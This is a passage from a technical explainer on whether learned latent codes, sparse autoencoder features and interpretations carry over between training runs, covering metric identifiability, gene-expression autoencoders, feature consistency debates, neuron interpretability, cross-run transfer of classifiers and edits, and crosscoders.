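People often interpret a plot of latent codes by looking at which points are close together. A nonlinear change of the code can reverse even the order of the distances. For example, three images might have the codes (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The first code is 2 away from the second and 3 away from the third. The map h(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) changes the codes to (0, 0), (2, 4) and (0, 3). The second code is now 4.47 away from the first and the third is still 3 away, so the third has become the first code's nearest neighbour. A decoder that first undoes h still produces the same three images.

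The decoded images provide a measure of distance that doesn't have this problem. Let γ(t) be a path through the code, with t running from 0 to 1. Decoding every point on it gives a gradually changing image, and the total amount of change is

ℓ = ∫₀¹ ||d/dt g(γ(t))|| dt.

In the second run, the corresponding path is h(γ(t)) and the decoder is g∘h⁻¹. The decoded images are g(h⁻¹(h(γ(t)))) = g(γ(t)), the same as in the first run, so the path has the same length. The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them. Since h pairs every path in one latent space with a path of equal length in the other, the distance between corresponding codes is the same in both runs.

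If the first run's decoder has perpendicular columns of length 1, the shortest path from (0, 0) to (2, 0) is a straight line of length 2. In the second run, the same endpoints have codes (0, 0) and (2, 4). The straight line between these codes has length 2.96 when measured through the decoder, because the images along it gain slant and then lose it again. The shortest path follows the curve z′₂ = z′₁² and has length 2, as in the first run.

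Syrota and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a theory in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*. They prove that relations between codes, such as distances, angles and volumes, are identifiable under mild assumptions and without labelled data. They do not try to make the coordinates themselves identifiable. In their experiments, these distances were also more reliable than straight-line distances.

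The proof applies only to models that generate the same data, and real runs do so only approximately. A shortest path may also cross a region with few training examples, where two decoders can differ considerably. The result also depends on how we measure change in the output. With squared pixel differences, for instance, moving a thin stroke slightly to one side can count as a larger change than altering its shape, so a reproducible distance need not match what people mean by similarity.

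Neighbourhoods defined by straight-line distance can still be fairly stable in practice. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) trained autoencoders on descriptions of RNA splicing, the process by which cells include or skip segments of a gene's transcript. They checked whether neighbourhoods stayed similar when they changed the architecture, the initial weights or the sample of training data, and found rank correlations typically between 0.70 and 0.95. This is stronger support for general statements about which examples lie close together than for a claim about one particular pair.

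### 4,200 models of gene expression

Biologists often have to decide how much they can conclude from a single compressed code. A gene expression dataset records the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. Researchers compress it, hoping that some coordinates will correspond to cell types, mutations or biological processes.

Way, Zietz and colleagues (2020), in *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities learns complementary biological representations*, tested how much such findings depend on the choice of model. They used three datasets, from adult tumours, healthy adult tissue and childhood cancers. Their five algorithms were PCA, ICA, a VAE, a denoising autoencoder (which learns to reconstruct data from a corrupted copy) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF, which describes each sample as a sum of nonnegative parts). They trained each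 algorithm on real and shuffled versions of each dataset, with 28 code sizes from 2 to 200 coordinates and five initialisations per size, for a total of 4,200 models.

The models' weight matrices were compared using SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards low-variance directions. On the tumour data, PCA, ICA and NMF were highly stable across initialisations at every code size. The VAEs were largely stable, but somewhat less so at larger sizes. The denoising autoencoders were unstable, especially with small codes. Between different code sizes, PCA and ICA again gave very similar solutions, the VAEs were relatively similar, and the denoising autoencoders were the least similar.

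SVCCA ignores linear changes of axes, so these scores do not show that individual coordinates recur. Way and colleagues used this property to check the method. ICA is a rotation of PCA, so the two should get nearly perfect scores, and they did. But their individual coordinates captured different biology. ICA, for example, matched more known gene sets than any other algorithm, including PCA. Labelling the PCA coordinates would therefore have produced different findings from labelling the ICA coordinates, although both sets contained the same information.

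Code size also affected which features a VAE learned. When Way and colleagues increased a VAE's code from two coordinates to three, its reconstructions of blood samples suddenly improved. The new model had a coordinate associated with neutrophils, which make up about half of white blood cells. The neutrophil signal was strongest in a VAE with 14 coordinates, and it appeared at some other sizes but not all. A researcher who trained a single model could therefore have found the neutrophil coordinate or missed it, depending on the code size.

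Way and colleagues counted how many known gene sets had a significant match among the coordinates. Pooling the five initialisations of an algorithm raised this number substantially, especially for the autoencoders, whose runs differ most. Pooling all the algorithms raised it further, and most of the gene sets found by only one algorithm came from autoencoders. Some of the increase is expected, since five runs have five times as many coordinates and so more chances of a match. Still, it suggests that runs can differ because each captures a different part of the biology, not because one of them is wrong.

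Searching through many models also makes chance findings more likely. For each dataset, Way and colleagues had 30,850 coordinates. The one that best separated male from female tumour samples had a p-value of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. A strict correction for 30,850 tests would lower the usual limit of 0.05 to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which this result would just miss. That correction is too harsh here, because many of the coordinates are near-copies of each other. The ten genes with the largest weights all lie on the X chromosome, which is better evidence than the p-value that the coordinate is related to sex.

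Testing a coordinate on new data avoids the problem. One VAE coordinate separated childhood nerve-cell tumours with extra copies of the gene MYCN from those without. It made the same separation in cell lines that were not used to train the VAE or choose the coordinate, with a p-value of 0.004. Data from outside the run therefore support the label "MYCN" for this coordinate, even if another run would spread the same signal over several coordinates.

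Way and colleagues trained a classifier on all 30,850 coordinates to detect alterations in the cancer gene TP53. It used only 317 of them, from a mixture of algorithms and code sizes, and performed about as well as a classifier trained on the original gene measurements. Pooling the models therefore preserved the information about TP53 and helped with interpretation, but did not improve accuracy.

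### A convincing label is weak evidence

Language models usually have no second dataset like the MYCN cell lines, so researchers tend to rely on how well a written explanation predicts a latent's activations. A control experiment shows that this test can prove little. Researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In many settings, the latents' explanations and the SAEs' reconstructions scored about as well as those for trained transformers.

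One proposed reason is that text is already sparse. Each passage contains only a few of the many possible words, and random weights largely preserve the differences between words. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active on a particular word, and "responds to this word" is an accurate explanation of it. But this explanation describes a property of the text rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

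The control shows that a high average explanation score cannot establish that SAE features depend on what the network learned. It doesn't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless, since some clearly do depend on learned computation, such as latents that respond to an idea across many wordings. Recurrence across seeds is better evidence of this dependence, because the features of SAEs trained on random transformers recur far less often. It isn't conclusive either, since the first principal component in the slant and thickness example recurred in every run and still mixed the two factors.

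Failing to find a latent for a concept in an SAE is also weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. The SAE may have spread the concept over several latents, or left it out and learned other concepts that another run would have left out instead.

### Removing latents from a physics network

If a latent's label is unreliable, we might instead remove the latent and see what changes. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) did this in *PHYSSAE* with physics-informed neural networks, which take a position and a time and return the solution of an equation, such as the temperature of a heated rod. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three 512-latent SAEs for each network.

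Two SAEs trained on the same network had largely different dictionaries. After one-to-one matching, the mean cosine between their decoder directions was 0.35, and only 1.5 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.7. That mean is not far above chance, since the activations have 128 dimensions and the best of 512 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.27 with a given latent.

Patil and colleagues nevertheless reached the same causal conclusion for all six equations. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, they picked the latent whose activation correlated best with it. They then removed that latent's contribution from the network and measured the smallest part of the domain that contained 80 per cent of the resulting change. This part averaged 32 per cent of the domain, compared with 59 per cent when they removed a PCA or ICA component. They conclude that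 localised effects are a property of the network's representation, not of any particular dictionary.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The network's output is a linear function of the layer they studied, so removing latent k changes the output by

Δu = zₖ (w · dₖ),

where w holds the output weights. The second factor is the same everywhere, so the change has exactly the same shape as the latent's activation. An SAE latent is zero over much of the domain because training made it sparse, whereas a principal component is almost never exactly zero. The smaller footprint therefore follows largely from sparsity, which every seed will produce. A sparse linear dictionary did nearly as well on average, at 34 per cent, and better on three of the six equations.

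A fairer control compares the chosen latent with other latents of similar average activation. Under the paper's definition, a negative difference means the chosen latent has the more concentrated effect. The difference was negative for only two equations and positive for four, yet the positive values are presented as favourable. The stability claim is also about different physics networks, not different SAEs trained on one network, and the reported spreads, from 0.11 to 0.33, are larger than the 0.05 given in the text.

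The study does illustrate the kind of conclusion that could still hold with a different dictionary. The claim "The network contains a component with a localised effect" doesn't refer to a particular latent, so it can be true in every run even if no latent recurs. Establishing this would require repeating the whole procedure with each SAE seed and comparing the conclusions.

### Is there one correct set of features?

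Researchers disagree about whether it is a problem that dictionaries change between runs. In their 2025 position paper on feature consistency, Song and colleagues argue that agreement between runs should be a priority. If features depend on the seed, one team cannot build on another's labels, and findings about a feature may apply only to the SAE it came from.

They also argue that high consistency is achievable. To measure it, they match the latents of two SAEs one-to-one and average the absolute cosine similarities between the matched decoder vectors. With suitable architecture and training, TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations scored 0.80. On synthetic data, the score was a good indicator of how well the SAEs had recovered the true features. On real activations, features that matched more closely also had more similar explanations.

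A mean of 0.80 is close to what Nelson and colleagues measured on Pythia-160M, and some latents could still have no counterpart. It is better evidence that researchers can improve consistency than that they can already rely on it for any given latent.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that there is a unique set of features. They define canonical units as a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They tested completeness by moving latents from a large SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. Some of these latents could replace similar latents in the small SAE. Others improved its reconstruction when added, so they carried information the small SAE had missed.

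A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE to test whether that SAE's latents can be broken down. It reconstructs each direction from a few more basic ones. In one experiment, a latent for Einstein split into parts that corresponded to "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A smaller SAE often had latents similar to these parts.

The first experiment is strong evidence that a small dictionary is incomplete. The second shows that a direction is roughly a sum of others, but not that the network handles the parts separately. The network might use "Einstein" as a single unit in its later computation. The meta-SAE is also itself an SAE, so its parts are no more certain to be basic than the latents it decomposes.

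Leask and colleagues mainly vary the size of the dictionary, while Song and colleagues vary the seed. Both could be right. Every run with 4,000 latents might find the same "scientist" latent, and every run with 50,000 might find the same "Einstein" latent. The features would then be consistent across runs at each size, but there would be no reason to treat either size's features as the correct ones.

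A third position is to treat an SAE as one useful decomposition among several. Paulo and Belrose draw this conclusion from their seed comparison, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the SAE size that suits the task. One decomposition is enough when the aim is to find something that can be checked independently. If an engineer uses a latent to find mislabelled training examples, it doesn't matter whether another run would have had the same latent. But one decomposition is not enough to support claims about the whole list of features, such as how many features a network has or whether a concept is absent.

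The remaining position is that the axes are the wrong thing to study, and that researchers should describe subspaces or the whole map instead. The finding that unstable latents span similar subspaces in different runs points this way. Dooms and Gauderis provide further evidence from bilinear autoencoders, whose latents are sums of products of pairs of inputs. If the matrix B computes the latents from these products, the matrix A = BᵀB describes the whole reconstruction. Rotating the latents replaces B with QB, and

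(QB)ᵀ(QB) = BᵀQᵀQB = BᵀB,

so A doesn't depend on the axes. For two autoencoders, Dooms and Gauderis compute the similarity

2 tr(AᵀA′) / (||A||² + ||A′||²),

which is 1 only if the two reconstructions are identical. For autoencoders trained on the language model Qwen3-0.6B, it was above 99 per cent across seeds. It fell significantly when they compared the autoencoders with the strongest and the weakest sparsity penalty, so the map as a whole still depends on the training objective.

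This agreement isn't surprising, since linear autoencoders also find the same subspace in every run. But people cannot read a large matrix or a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, so Dooms and Gauderis look for small groups of interacting latents and plot the three most important dimensions of each group. In one group, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle. They inspected about 50 groups, found some curved structure in roughly half, and published the most interesting ones. A description such as "these digits form a circle" remains true after a rotation, but somebody still has to decide which latents belong together, and that decision could differ between runs.

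### Are a network's own neurons better units?

All these positions assume that researchers need an autoencoder to find features. The usual reason is that single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish this account, but he challenged it on 15 October 2026 in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. One of its best-known examples is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower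 its activation.

He attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another. The meanings look unrelated only to someone who doesn't know the steps between them. In an example quoted on the blog thezvi, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

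Cammarata also gives figures for language models. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to the Hindustan Times, he now judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. For the newer and larger Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's two poles separately, apparently meaning its positive and negative activations. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

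With a sample of 500, the statistical error on the 70 per cent figure is about 4 percentage points. Deciding what counts as one meaning is harder. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He considers the definition too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. According to the review on thezvi, the two figures in the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent also aren't directly comparable. Cammarata himself calls the audit preliminary, and the technical paper describing it has not yet appeared.

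*NeuronScope* (2026), which predates the essay, shows how much the number of jobs a neuron has depends on the definition of a job. It uses language models to break down a neuron's behaviour into simple conditions, then groups them by meaning. For instance, it can split one neuron's behaviour into a cluster for causes and another for prepositions. Cammarata might call these offshoots of one job, while someone with a stricter definition would count two. As with the random-transformer control, applying the same audit to random directions in the same layers would show how often a determined observer finds a common theme where there is none.

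Nanda also objects that even if people understand much of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron with an innocent meaning could play a different role in combination with others.

Neurons do have one clear advantage over SAE latents. The activation function gives the neurons' axes a special status, and two people who study the same network see the same neurons, so their conclusions don't depend on an autoencoder's seed.

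"This neuron detects V shapes" may be a lasting fact about one published network. But that network was trained from one random seed, and the image classifiers that Godfrey and colleagues joined together did not simply have the same neurons in a different order. Finding out whether every network trained in the same way has a neuron for V shapes, or whether some spread the same information over several neurons, would take at least a second training run.

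## Can a classifier, a label or an edit be carried over to another run?

People who retrain a network may want to reuse what they built on the first run. This could be a classifier that takes the code as its input, a list of feature labels, or an edit, such as removing one feature to change the output.

A classifier attached unchanged to a retrained encoder usually fails. For the four images with size ±3 and slant ±1, the rule "z₂ > 0" finds positive slant in run A. After the 45-degree rotation, the same rule in run B selects the two small digits, (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), whatever their slant. It is right about slant for two of the four images, which is no better than guessing.

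Moschella and colleagues saw the same failure with real classifiers. They trained classifiers on the codes of one pretrained language model and attached them to another with a different architecture. On TREC, a collection of questions sorted by type, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) fell from 91.7 to 21.5. On DBpedia, a collection of texts sorted by topic, it fell from 98.6 to 7.0.

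### Fitting a map from paired inputs

If we can run the same images through both encoders, each image gives us a pair of codes. We can then fit a map from run B's codes to run A's and place it between the new encoder and the old classifier. With the codes of the two runs in the rows of X and Y, the best linear map is

M = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX,

which minimises ||X − YM||². If we expect only a rotation or reflection, we can use the Procrustes solution instead. In the four-image example, either map recovers the original codes exactly, and the old rule works again.

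A linear map can also undo stretching and shearing, but it has at least twice as many numbers to estimate, so a rotation is safer when there are few pairs. However, a rotation has to fit all of run A's coordinates together, and those with the largest variance affect the fit most. A classifier that depends on a low-variance coordinate such as slant may therefore do worse with a fitted rotation than with a linear map, which fits each coordinate separately.

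Neither map can undo bending, and the error may not show on the images used for the fit. Suppose run B's code is (z₁, z₂ + z₁²). The four images then have the codes (3, 10), (3, 8), (−3, 10) and (−3, 8). Size squared is 9 for all four, so subtracting 9 from the second coordinate recovers their slant exactly. But a digit of average size with slant 1 has the code (0, 1), and the fitted map gives it a slant of −8. A more flexible map, such as a small neural network, could learn the bend if the pairs included digits of many sizes.

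Researchers also use fitted maps to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, which they call stitching. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced trainable stitching layers in 2015. For example, in the image classifiers of Godfrey and colleagues, described earlier, a full linear map worked better than reordering and rescaling the units.

### Describing an input by its angles to anchors

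Relative representations, the method that Moschella and colleagues proposed, need no fitted map. We choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by the cosines between its code and the codes of the anchors:

r(x) = (cos(z, a₁), cos(z, a₂), …, cos(z, aₘ)).

Here z is the code of x, and a₁ to aₘ are the codes of the m anchors. If z is (3, 1) and two anchor images have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosines are 3/√10 and 1/√10, or about 0.95 and 0.32.

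In run B, the rotation turns (3, 1) into (2.83, −1.41) and the anchors into (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The lengths are unchanged and the dot products with the anchors are still 3 and 1, so the cosines are again 0.95 and 0.32. A classifier that takes these two cosines as its input gives the same answer in both runs.

The method works only for a classifier trained on relative representations from the start, not one already trained on raw codes. It also needs the same anchors in both runs, and anchors are paired inputs. But it requires no fitting and no access to the other run's codes, only knowledge of which inputs are the anchors.

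This process loses some information. The codes (3, 1) and (6, 2) point in the same direction, so they have the same cosines with the anchors, and a decoder receives the same input for both. If there are fewer anchors than coordinates, some codes that point in different directions also have the same cosines.

Shifting the codes changes the cosines. If run B adds 2 to every first coordinate, the example's cosines become 0.98 and 0.96. Subtracting each run's mean code removes the shift, and many networks already centre their codes. Stretching is harder to correct. Dividing size by 3 turns (3, 1) into (1, 1), and both cosines become 0.71.

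### How well did relative representations work?

In the original 2022 experiments, Moschella and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on MNIST with relative representations. Joining the encoder of one run to the decoder of another gave a mean squared error of 2.83, compared with nearly 98 for raw codes. But the relative representation made each run slightly worse, raising the error of matching encoders and decoders from 0.66 to 1.18. For VAEs with relative representations, the error was 2.97 with the matching decoder and 13.43 with another run's. Results on the colour photographs of CIFAR-100 varied a lot between seeds, with the joined plain autoencoders averaging an error of 18.03 with a standard deviation of 12.46.

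The method also worked to some extent across languages. The team trained a classifier to recognise positive product reviews in English, then attached it to language models for Spanish, French and Japanese. The anchors were either reviews translated from English or matching sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Language of the encoder | Raw codes | Relative, translated reviews | Relative, Wikipedia sentences |
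|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

With only two classes, guessing would score about 50. The Wikipedia sentences have little to do with product reviews, yet they worked nearly as well as the translated reviews for two of the three foreign languages.

Scores fell more on tasks that need finer distinctions. A classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, scored 78.9 with the vision model it was trained on and between 30.8 and 48.3 with three others. A classifier for a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 scored 91.9 with its original model and between 76.8 and 84.3 with the others. Small differences in the cosines matter little when the classes are far apart, but they can easily change the predicted class when the classes are similar, such as two dog breeds.

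All of this assumes that a change of seed or architecture preserves angles. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026), a newer comparison of five language models, suggests that this holds only roughly. It computed the distances between every two of 160 prose passages in each model, then correlated those distances between models. The average rank correlation was 0.64 at the last layer but only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the networks. A passage had the same nearest neighbour in two models about a third of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent by chance. A second set of passages gave similar results. The comparison was between different models rather than different seeds of one model, but the results show that the layer matters, so anchors should be more useful near the output than halfway through the network.

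### Translating without any pairs

If we have codes from both runs but don't know which ones belong to the same input, we can still try to align the two clouds of points by their shape. Rishi Jha and colleagues did this for text embeddings from different models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They trained networks to translate each model's embeddings into a shared space and back out. Part of the loss rewards translations that another network can't distinguish from real embeddings of the target model, and another part rewards round trips that return an embedding to where it started. The translations were often very close to the target model's own embeddings of the same texts.

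This can work only if the cloud has a distinctive shape. The four image codes (±3, ±1) form a rectangle, which looks the same when flipped about its long axis. An alignment that reverses the slant of every digit therefore fits the cloud perfectly, but a slant classifier that uses it is wrong about every image. A single known pair would reveal the mistake. Text embeddings apparently have enough irregular structure to avoid this problem, but a VAE's codes may be too close to a round Gaussian.

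The two collections of inputs must also be similar. If run A's codes come mostly from ones and run B's mostly from eights, the best match between the two clouds of codes will pair codes for different digits.

The table shows which differences between runs the paired methods can correct. "Fails" means the method cannot correct the difference, although a small distortion may do little harm.

| Difference between the runs | Fitted rotation | Fitted linear map | Relative representations |
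|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Works | Works | Works |
| Shift of all codes | Works after centring | Works after centring | Works after centring |
| Same rescaling of all coordinates | Works if the fit includes a scale | Works | Works |
| Stretching of one coordinate | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Bending | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Information missing from run B's code | Fails | Fails | Fails |

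### Does removing a feature do the same thing in another SAE?

With an SAE, people often want to transfer an edit instead of a classifier. A researcher might find a latent in one SAE whose removal changes a model's output in a useful way, and a colleague with a different SAE for the same model might want to make the same change. (If both can use the same SAE, the problem doesn't arise.)

Li, whose controls and error formula appeared earlier, tested this directly on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a latent's contribution at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. He then did the same with the latent's match in an SAE from another seed, giving a change δ′. The output error is

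ε = Σ ||δ′ − δ||² / Σ ||δ||²,

where the sums run over a set of images that neither SAE was trained on. A pair passes the output test if ε is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the original change. For example, if the matching latent changes the output in exactly the right direction but only half as strongly, ε is 0.25 and the pair just passes.

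In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs and sampled 128 latents from each. Li then used decoder cosine similarity and the Hungarian method to match each sampled latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
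| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

No pair passed in the controls with random decoder directions or shuffled matches, so these passes are very unlikely to be due to chance. The exact percentages depend on Li's choice of 0.25 as the limit. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 7.5 per cent of pairs passed with a limit of 0.1 and 16.3 per cent with a limit of 0.5. In layer 11, the figures were 61.1 and 74.9 per cent.

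The rule in the table's third column is much like Paulo and Belrose's rule for shared latents. Every pair that passed the output test also met this rule. But at DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 failed the output test. A count of shared latents can therefore considerably overstate how many edits will transfer.

The differences between the settings are harder to explain because the settings vary in encoder, layer and SAE width. The SAEs at DINOv2 layer 6 were also much less sparse than those at layer 11, with 552 active latents per image patch compared with 76.

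A latent in one SAE might correspond to several in another, so Li also tried replacing it with a combination. Even a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's latents raised the number of passes only slightly, from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in GPT-2 span similar subspaces in different runs, but this doesn't guarantee that such combinations will work. An edit also depends on when the latents are active, which can differ even when the subspaces are similar.

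### Predicting whether an edit will transfer

Running the rest of the network for every pair is slow, so Li looked for a faster test. He compared what the two latents add at the edited layer, using the earlier formula for the error, 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity and r is the size ratio. His layer rule predicts that an edit will transfer if this error is at most 0.25.

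With r = 1 and both cosines at 0.95, the error is about 0.20, so the rule predicts a pass. If ρ is only 0.60, the error is 0.86 and the rule predicts a failure, although the directions match just as well.

For given values of c and ρ, the error in this formula is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two latents are always active together, so the usual threshold of 0.7 is too low for selecting edits that will transfer.

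In each setting, the layer rule was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs, while a rule based only on the cosines of the encoder rows and decoder directions was wrong for 57 to 86. Li came up with the layer rule after seeing the first results, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the rule also did better than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents.

The layer rule is also fast. At DINOv2 layer 6, it took 0.010 seconds per pair on top of a step that both tests need, while the output test took 1.081 seconds.

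However, agreement at the edited layer doesn't guarantee agreement at the output. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a third set of images, so the later layers increased the difference between the two edits. Li recommends using the layer error to screen pairs and keeping the output test for edits whose final effect matters.

The study covers only removing latents in vision encoders, so it doesn't show whether the same proportion would transfer in language models or for edits that strengthen a feature.

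### Do labels transfer along with edits?

Li also tried to test whether latents that pass the output test keep their labels. He used photographs in which people had outlined objects such as dogs and chairs, and named a latent after an object if at least half of its activity fell inside that object's outlines. The latent also had to keep the name on a second set of images. More than nine in ten of the sampled latents got no name, so he could not make the comparison he had planned.

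A rough label like "dog" might carry over to another run even where an edit doesn't, since two latents can both respond to dogs but to different parts of them. Among the named pairs at DINOv2 layer 11, the names agreed for all 165 that passed the output test and for 17 of the 18 that failed. At SigLIP layer 11, they agreed for all 24 that passed and all 12 that failed. There are too few named pairs to estimate how often a label carries over when an edit doesn't.

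Anyone who wants to reuse a label can test it as they would a new one, without relying on such averages. They can check whether the label predicts when the matched latent in the new SAE is active.

### Training one dictionary on several networks

Researchers can train a single dictionary on several networks at once instead of matching separate dictionaries after training. Each network gets its own decoder directions, but they all share one list of latents, so latent 17 in one network corresponds to latent 17 in another by construction.

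A crosscoder does this for two versions of a model, usually one before and one after fine-tuning (further training for a purpose such as chat). It combines the activations of both versions into a single code f and reconstructs each version with its own decoder:

base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base), chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat).

If latent j has a long decoder direction for the chat model and a zero-length one for the base model, researchers call it chat-only and may conclude that fine-tuning created the feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that nothing in the standard loss makes latents exclusive to one model. Researchers infer exclusivity from the decoder lengths after training.

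This inference can be wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways in which an L1 penalty makes a shared feature look exclusive. The penalty on each latent is its activation times the sum of its two decoder lengths,

fⱼ (||dⱼ(base)|| + ||dⱼ(chat)||).

Complete shrinkage, as they call it, happens when the penalty removes a feature that is present but weak. Suppose a latent has activation 1, and its feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length, the best decoder length d minimises (a − d)² + 0.4d, where a is the feature's strength. This gives d = a − 0.2, or zero if a is less than 0.2. The chat decoder therefore has length 0.8 and the base decoder has length zero, so the latent looks chat-only even though the base model also has the feature.

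In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with separate latents for the two models. If activations and decoder directions have size 1, a single shared latent has a penalty of 1 · (1 + 1) = 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same direction have a total penalty of 1 · (1 + 0) + 1 · (0 + 1) = 2, so the loss is the same for both solutions. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because it limits the number of active latents, and the shared solution uses one where the separate solution uses two.

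To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only latent and calculated how much its contribution should be scaled to best match the base model's activations. They then divided this scale by the equivalent one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. They repeated the calculation for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and for the part it misses. A high ratio for the reconstructed part indicates decoupling, and a high ratio for the missing part indicates shrinkage.

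They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most had at least one of the two problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer chat-only latents, and almost none of them had either problem. These latents included some for false information and several kinds of refusal.

Crosscoders can also miss real differences between models, because of a bias towards shared features described in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on several pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including two copies of the same layer, two different layers, and the same layer at two points in training. When they used TopK or a joint penalty, they found no latents exclusive to one side of a pair. Finding no exclusive latents is therefore weak evidence that two networks have the same features.

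Comparing two separately trained networks is harder than comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, which starts out with the same features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two language models trained from scratch, one of them a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Crosscoders for fine-tuned models usually show three clear groups of latents, one shared and one for each model, but no such groups appeared here. The paper counted 18,940 latents as shared, but only by setting wide limits on how much the decoder lengths could differ.

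### Does a shared dictionary contain the features that separate runs find?

Universal SAEs extend the idea to networks with different architectures. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 6,144 latents on the vision models DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations, and used the code to reconstruct the activations of all three. A latent that helped to reconstruct only one model's activations would leave large errors in the other two, so the loss favours features that all three models share.

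Over a thousand latents were active about equally often in all three models, and these tended to matter most for the reconstruction. Others were active mainly in one model, including some that were active only in DINOv2 and responded to perspective lines or tilted scenes.

Thasarathan and colleagues then trained a separate SAE on each model and matched its latents with those of the universal SAE. The share of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5 was only 23 per cent for SigLIP, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 38 per cent for ViT. They conclude that universal training finds some features that separate training may not. But two SAEs trained separately on the same model would also differ, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between seeds. Either way, finding a feature in a universal SAE is not evidence that a separate run would find it.

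Joint training can also make networks appear to agree more than they do. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a shared dictionary on four small language models and compared it with earlier methods. One of these, SPARC, selects the active latents jointly for all four models, so they always activate the same ones. With this joint selection, activation strengths correlated better in SPARC than in SharedSAE. When the latents were selected separately for each model, they correlated better in SharedSAE, and SPARC's explained variance for Gemma-3 fell from 0.631 to 0.251.

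SharedSAE avoids much of this by using a single model to select the latents in half of the training steps. When each model was used alone to select latents, SharedSAE explained 0.803 of the variance on average, compared with 0.831 for separate SAEs. The correlation between models' activations was 1.8 times as high with SharedSAE as with separate SAEs whose latents had been matched.

Labels transferred fairly well between the four models. Ognev and colleagues selected labels that scored at least 0.9 in at least one model for how clearly they identified their latent. These labels averaged 0.85 across all four models, but only 17 per cent of latents had one. The effects of the latents transferred less well. Scores for how clearly a label fits correlated at 0.93 between models, but scores for whether changing the latent has the effect the label suggests correlated at only 0.37. As in Li's experiments,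 a label that correctly describes when a latent is active may not describe what editing that latent will do.

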